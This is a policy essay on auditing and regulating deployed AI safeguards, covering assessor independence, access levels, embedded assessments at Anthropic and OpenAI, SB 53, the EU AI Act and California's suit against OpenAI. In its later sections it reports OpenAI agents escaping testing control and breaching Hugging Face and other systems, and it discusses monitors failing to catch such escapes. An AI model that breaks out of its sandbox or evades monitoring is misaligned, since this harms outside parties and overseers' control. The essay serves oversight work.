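Any large fine creates some temptation to cheat. The pollution gap Zou found was widest in counties close to breaking the limit, and Chinese officials manipulated data that could affect their careers. A regulator that raises fines for poor upkeep should therefore also spend more on checking the measurements.

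### Whether inspections reduce harm

These calculations show when an operator would gain from upkeep, but they don't show that real inspections make people safer. Some of the best evidence on this comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

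Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms than at the others (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 18 percent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (interval: 8 to 51 percent). Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. According to Levine, the fall in injuries seemed to last for at least five years.

The researchers measured injuries through workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that employers keep for safety regulators, because inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order employers to fill them. An inspection could therefore raise the number of recorded injuries even as the workplace became safer.

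Levine told Congress that the random selection made the study comparable to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor was more cautious and rated the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which firms were in the agency's selection pool, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. The two groups had similar trends before the inspections, which supports the result, but other differences could have contributed to it.

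The study covers single-site firms with at least ten employees in dangerous industries in one state. It measures what happened to firms after an inspection, but the fines in the previous example are meant to work mainly through the threat of inspection. Levine says his method does not capture how that threat affects other workplaces.

The comparison between workplace and AI inspections is weaker still for other reasons. An injured worker usually knows where the injury happened and can file a claim, while harm from malware is hard to trace to a chatbot. Serious AI incidents may also be too rare or too poorly recorded for researchers to detect a 9 percent fall. A machine guard may keep working for years after an inspector orders it, but a repaired filter starts to become less effective once attackers change their methods. So there is little reason to expect one AI inspection to have a five-year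 effect.

A regulator starting to inspect AI services could produce more direct evidence by choosing operators at random from a list of all those eligible, and keeping the list so that researchers can identify the ones not chosen. An outside team could then send the same new attacks to the chosen and unchosen operators, before and after the inspections, and compare the share of attacks each group catches. There are too few frontier developers for such a study, but it might work with the much larger number of businesses and public bodies that run services on rented models.

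## Choosing assessors and their terms of access

An assessor needs access to a company's systems and staff to find out whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts. The company usually chooses the assessor and decides what they may see, so it could neglect upkeep and still get a good report by picking a lenient assessor or showing only its best-maintained systems.

### Who selects and pays the assessor

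An operator that chooses and pays its own assessor can start quickly and pick skilled people it trusts with its secrets. But the assessor then has a reason to keep the operator happy. Suppose a bad report would lose an assessor $300,000 in expected future profit from the operator. If a second assessor repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, and always catches a false report, the first assessor still gains from lying unless getting caught would cost it at least $1.5m. If a regulator assigns the assessor and pays it from a common fund, the operator has no future business to withhold, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying.

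The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to submit environmental audits but chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which had several parts:

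- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians carried out back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

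The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the plants were selected at random, this is strong evidence that the reform worked as a whole. The effect of any single part is less certain, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks were introduced together.

AI assessors could back-check a filter by having a second team send the same attacks to the same version a few days later. A judgement about whether a company takes its alerts seriously would be harder to repeat. Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors, and few organisations can currently examine a frontier developer from the inside. The Gujarat system would work better for the many operators that rent models, because standard tests could cover more of the work.

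Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). The signatories want frontier companies to use assessors that the companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. These conditions would still allow an ordinary fee, so an assessor hoping for next year's contract could face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. The signatories also want funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

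Assessors can instead take no fee. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI systems, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. It still depends on those companies, because they can refuse it access for future assessments.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for favourable auditors. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. This body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

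### What the assessor may see

Greater access costs more and exposes more secrets, but lets an assessor rule out more ways a good result could be wrong. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor can conclude | What the assessor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
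| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring fault in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, records of past incidents, interviews across several teams | The company followed its stated policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
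| 3: High | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major problem | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

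At the first level, an assessor could establish that a chatbot's filters caught 93 percent of the assessor's test attacks in June, but would largely have to take the company's word that an engineer responds to alarms at night. At the second level, the assessor could interview the engineers and compare the alert logs with the written policy. The assessor might still sample the best-run team, and would have to assume that nobody had altered the logs.

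Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible, so no one can yet offer the public an audit that rules out determined cheating.

Even an accurate audit can mislead if people apply its conclusions too widely. An assessor may correctly find that the main chatbot has good filters, but a version built for one large customer may have weaker ones. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with the same task in stages once someone connects it to other tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, instead of one model at a time.

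Companies worry that assessors will leak valuable secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) address this concern with examples from banks and nuclear plants in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI. An assessor can work on the company's own devices, stay away from unrelated projects, submit notes for screening before taking them out of the building, and agree to wait before joining a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

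Some of these protections also weaken the assessment. If the company manages the assessor's laptop, for example, it may be able to see which employees have been writing to the assessor.

Even the cheapest level would be too expensive for many smaller operators. The housing office from the earlier example could hardly spend $300,000 to check an assistant built on a rented model. A state purchasing agency could pay for one assessment of the developer's filters for hundreds of offices, and each office would then test its own permissions and reviewers.

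### How long the assessor stays

A fixed visit is the cheapest to arrange and limits what the assessor learns, but the operator knows when the assessor will leave. A flexible visit lets the assessor follow up on unexpected findings. In a continuous assessment, the assessor stays and can watch the system change.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access to its systems, documents and staff. Developers often change their models, tools and permissions, so a copy of the system prepared for an outside tester can soon be out of date. An embedded assessor can compare what managers say with what happens in practice and check whether a repair still works months later. After an incident, the investigation can start sooner because the assessor already knows the systems and has signed the legal agreements.

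They want a detailed public report at least every quarter. Without upkeep, the catch rate of the filter in the earlier example would fall to 81 percent in the three months between quarterly reports and to 51 percent in the year between annual ones. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

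Early pilots support giving assessors access inside the company more than they support keeping them there permanently. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Nobody has compared a permanent team with one that returns every few months. Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned with how developers use AI internally, but much of the argument also applies to public chatbots, because the logs and staff behind a chatbot's monitor are inside the company too.

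A permanent assessor may also come to think like one of the company's employees. As an earlier section described, the firms that ran pollution monitors in China became less reliable after cities gave them other contracts. Rotating the team would reduce this risk, but the company would have to explain its systems to new people each time.

An assessment needs enough people as well as enough time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Security companies may benefit from demand for larger audits, but the objection is reasonable. A team of six could examine a few safety layers well if it reported clearly which ones it had left out.

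### Who may edit the report

A company has a legitimate reason to remove details from an assessor's report if they could help an attacker. But if it can remove anything it likes, readers can't tell whether a report is short because the assessor found little or because the company cut a lot.

Charnock and colleagues would let the company see the report first and remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the cuts affect the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also calls for a time limit on redaction. METR followed a similar practice in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

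The terms were less open when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. They said they expected more transparency in future.

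Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would distort the public record. If ten operators agreed to assessments and the four with the worst upkeep withdrew, the public would see only six reports, all fairly good. Announcing each assessment when it starts would at least let the public notice that four reports were missing.

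### What happens after a bad finding

Before the work starts, the company and the assessor should agree on who will hear about a serious problem. A senior safety manager can act fastest, but may be the person who neglected the system. The board can overrule that manager, although it has an interest in keeping a profitable service running. A government body is more independent and may have the power to require changes, but may be slower and have fewer people who understand the system.

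Charnock and colleagues propose combining these options. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the worst would eventually go to government if the company still failed to act. The company would publish its plan for responding to the recommendations and report on its progress.

The agreement should also give the assessor time to test fixes. In their July–August pilot, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the fixes.

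Assessors also need protection from the company. The AI Evaluator Forum wants safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits over reasonable methods or unwelcome conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the assessor draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would be better off refusing access.

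### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and agreed

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent assessors "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic announced terms with METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Of these four, Apollo published the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News gives further details of Apollo's arrangement in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and of METR's arrangement with Anthropic in an earlier report, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers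 employee-level access*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Amodei pledged an ongoing arrangement | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models try to subvert human control, for agreed models and periods |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
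| Access limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute cuts without revealing what they contained | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

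OpenAI agreed not to withhold or remove information just because it was unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This gives readers some warning, although they may never learn what the employee said.

METR, another of OpenAI's assessors, will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model alignment, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones.

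Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics focused on where these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomed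 the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced, but concluded that the programme didn't meet the September commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and could ask the company to confirm things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reported that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls it had signed in September.

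The critics have the better case on whether OpenAI kept its promise, because ordinary employees don't need the company's permission to talk to colleagues about work. OpenAI is right that these are early arrangements, and Apollo may still find important problems within its four claims.

Who chooses the interviewees matters because only a few people may know about an undocumented problem. Suppose one engineer in twenty knows that nobody answers the night alerts. Ten interviews with randomly chosen engineers would have about a 40 percent chance of including someone who knows, and thirty would have about 79 percent. If the company chooses the engineers, the chance may be zero however many interviews there are.

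Anthropic's terms with METR come closer to employee access, but Anthropic doesn't offer them to every assessor. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes three tiers, with METR in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, so METR's terms may partly reflect its bargaining power.

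OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so a good result would be little evidence that ChatGPT's misuse filters still work.

### Employees as a source

An engineer who works on a monitor every day may notice its decline long before an assessor does. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell an assessor in conversation about concerns they haven't raised with management. For their highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who expose hidden computing work.

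California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list private assessors, and an unanswered alert or an outdated filter may not amount to a catastrophic danger.

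A dispute at OpenAI shows why this gap matters. In October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI verbally cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. These statements appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

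Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the dismissals pretextual and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang warned that remaining employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

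OpenAI gave a different account in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The company denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it remained committed to embedded assessment and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

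Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, or may use secrecy rules as a pretext. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, because those employees can't see what the three did wrong. Written rules on what staff may share with an assessor would help both employees and companies. An employee could point to the rules before speaking, and a company that dismissed someone would have to say which rule that person had broken.

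## What the law requires after deployment and how it is enforced

A regulator or a court can demand more than a company has agreed to show an assessor under contract, but only if there is a legal duty to enforce. Some laws require an operator to keep a safeguard working, but more often they require it to publish a plan, report incidents or tell the truth about its practices. An operator can meet all of these last requirements even if its misuse filter misses 30 percent of attacks.

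The table compares the EU's AI Act with two American state laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both state laws regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Duty to keep safeguards working | Duty to publish or report | Who can see compliance | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
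| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor performance throughout the system's life and correct faults | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | National authorities | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model secure | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
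| SB 53 | Comply with the developer's own published framework | Framework, reports on new models, and critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework; a state office receives incident reports in confidence | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Comply with the developer's own published framework | Framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; a state office receives incident reports | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | January 2027 |

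### Monitoring duties in the EU

The AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to maintain deployed systems. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. An operator can be either or both.

A provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and must check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must stay at an appropriate level throughout its life. A provider whose system passed every test at launch could therefore break the law later by letting any of these fall below that level.

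Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, and assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If they think the system has become dangerous, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short when harm takes a year to come to light.

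These duties depend on what the system is for. If the housing office were in Europe, it would owe the deployer's duties for an assistant that judged who qualified for housing assistance, because that use is high-risk. An assistant that only answered residents' questions would probably not be high-risk.

The Act does not classify a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, but its rules on systemic risk apply to the largest models. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help the developers of these models comply. The code covers cyber offence among other risks, so it covers harm to strangers that customers have little reason to complain about. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two.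 The code leaves much of the method to the developer, and officials checking whether a filter still works will need test results as well as the developer's description of its process.

### What SB 53 requires a developer to maintain

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year. The law's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

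These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer applies safeguards, uses outsiders to assess whether those safeguards are effective, and responds to incidents.

Because developers must comply with their published plans, they have something close to a duty to maintain their safety systems, but they decide what the plans promise. If a plan promises a monthly test of the filter against biological weapons misuse, skipping a month is a breach, but if it promises tests "as appropriate", the state would have to prove which tests were appropriate. The developer may also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise as little as the law allows.

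Several other provisions limit how much the law can do for a deployed safety layer:

- The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of property damage. A safeguard for one suicidal user, or a filter against ordinary fraud, falls outside it.
- Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A filter that decays while the model stays the same does not trigger one.
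- The law requires developers to review the framework once a year. The filter in the earlier example falls from a 95 percent catch rate to 51 percent in that time.
- Developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Nothing similar covers the current state of safeguards on public services.

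The duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", which must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported injury, so a duty to report that breach would probably depend on the deception clause, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies.

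The public may not learn about incidents that developers report, because the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and the law exempts them from public records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps useful details from attackers. But it also means that customers, insurers and voters can read a developer's framework but have no official record of how well the developer followed it.

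California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1m per violation and lets only the attorney general sue. Whether this deters neglect depends on how a court counts violations. In the earlier example, the operator gained $0.25m a month, or $3m a year, from neglect. If a court treated the whole year as one violation, the operator would still profit even if the state always caught it. If each of 12 skipped monthly tests were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12m, and a 25 percent chance of paying it would cancel the gain.

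An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 focuses mainly on developing frontier models, while Colorado's AI Act also covers businesses that deploy high-risk systems. The housing office therefore has no duties under SB 53, even though only the office can maintain the permissions and reviewers its assistant depends on.

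New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could build a staff able to recognize a neglected monitor, which may be harder for a general emergency agency.

An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let private bodies certify developers' safety work and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such a defence would reward upkeep only if developers lost the certificate when they stopped maintaining their safeguards. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help buyers avoid disreputable auditors, but an operator could still choose the most lenient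 auditor on it.

### Reporting deadlines that start with discovery

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer with a worse monitor can have more time to report. If the monitor catches a breach on the day it happens, the report is due by day 15. If the monitor misses the breach and an outsider points it out after 90 days, the report is due by day 105.

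An Australian case illustrates the gap. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The breach involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and came the month before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet California lists access to foreign health databases among the attacks that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If this is the same breach, OpenAI missed an early warning that might have led it to check its sandbox.

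The delay was not unusual. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. The framework should shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but discovering incidents sooner requires a better monitor.

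A law could address this by starting the reporting deadline when a reasonably maintained monitor would have detected the incident. A court would then have to decide what such a monitor would have detected, which is difficult without an agreed standard. A simpler rule would require operators to report both the date of the incident and the date they discovered it. SB 53 already requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident. If regulators published each operator's typical gap between the two dates, outsiders would have a rough measure of how well that operator's monitoring works.

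### Federal bills and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. Barmann (2026) wrote in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* on 16 November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Reuters describes a proposal that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. A security audit before release would not settle who checks the filters six months later.

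In September 2026, major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding, so no authority can fine a company just for ignoring it.

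A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company uses it to reassure customers. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while leaving the auditor's post empty might be sued for deception. California bases much of its case against OpenAI on a similar argument about public assurances.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, he served a subpoena on the company (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he filed what Reuters described as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

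The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Its caption does not cite SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Under its deception theory, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state says OpenAI actually ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. NPR reports that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

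These facts are awkward for OpenAI but do not settle the case. The court will need to know the exact wording of each assurance, when OpenAI made it and which systems it covered. "Constant oversight" could mean that a person watched every test, or that an automated monitor ran throughout. A monitor that ran continuously but missed the escape might satisfy a narrow reading of the phrase, though it would reassure few members of the public.

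The nuisance theory does not depend on anything OpenAI said. Under California law, a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing threatened businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighed the testing's social value. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The theory covers outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose interests customers and contracts tend not to account for.

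California would have a harder time showing that a risk to everyone is already a nuisance. It can point to the Hugging Face intrusion and several others, but its concerns about power grids and hospitals are mainly about possible future harm. A court would also have to weigh those risks against the value of testing dangerous models before release, which helps developers learn how to make them safe.

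### The dispute over what OpenAI withheld

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 loss-of-control events in its tests. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the events may have been minor.

California says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that, in response to its subpoenas, it received some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI also left detailed questions unanswered, according to Bonta's office, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered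 the public*.

Alabama had a similar complaint. Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* in September that OpenAI had not provided everything the state requested in its own subpoena.

OpenAI disputes California's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed steps taken since the breach, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned activity. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

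This last point is partly true, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. It may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court could ask whether the company took less care than others in the same position. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, other companies' failures would not make the promise true.

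The dispute over documents matters beyond this case because, if partial answers have few consequences, companies with more incidents gain more from withholding information. Companies under investigation do have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and subpoenas can be too broad. A judge can settle such disputes by examining the documents privately, but that may take months, and the safety layers may have changed by then.

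### What the remedies could do for upkeep

California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 events as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. That is less than the operator in the earlier example gains from two months of neglect, and it is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

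The count could be far higher if each misleading statement were a separate violation. If a court found that 100,000 people had each received one, the penalties would be $250m per defendant. Because the range is so wide, an operator deciding how much to spend on monitoring can't easily predict what neglect would cost.

A court order might do more for upkeep than a fine. The court could require OpenAI to run regular tests, respond to alerts by set deadlines and report to an outside assessor, and could punish it for disobeying. The order would create the specific upkeep duty that SB 53 leaves the developer to write. However, it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to update it as the technology changed. Otherwise, an order to keep one particular monitor running could oblige OpenAI to maintain an obsolete system.

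The suit concerns models in testing and does not cover most of ChatGPT's deployed safety layers. California says OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately removes or omits them in experiments. A win for the state would therefore show that courts can examine an AI company's monitoring, but it would provide no evidence about the condition of ChatGPT's filters.

### How deception law can reach a hidden technical state

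Courts have difficulty deciding how good a monitor ought to be. Under deception law, a court can decide the easier question of whether the monitor was as good as the operator claimed. The standard is the operator's own statement, which the court can compare with subpoenaed logs, and nobody needs to trace an injury to a particular lapse.

Suppose a chatbot's monitor was down for 31 hours in the last quarter, as in the sample report. The outage log would be strong evidence against the operator if the operator had told customers that it monitored every session around the clock, but would prove little if the operator had said only that it took monitoring seriously. If the operator had said nothing about monitoring, there might be no deception, and the state would need another legal basis for its claim.

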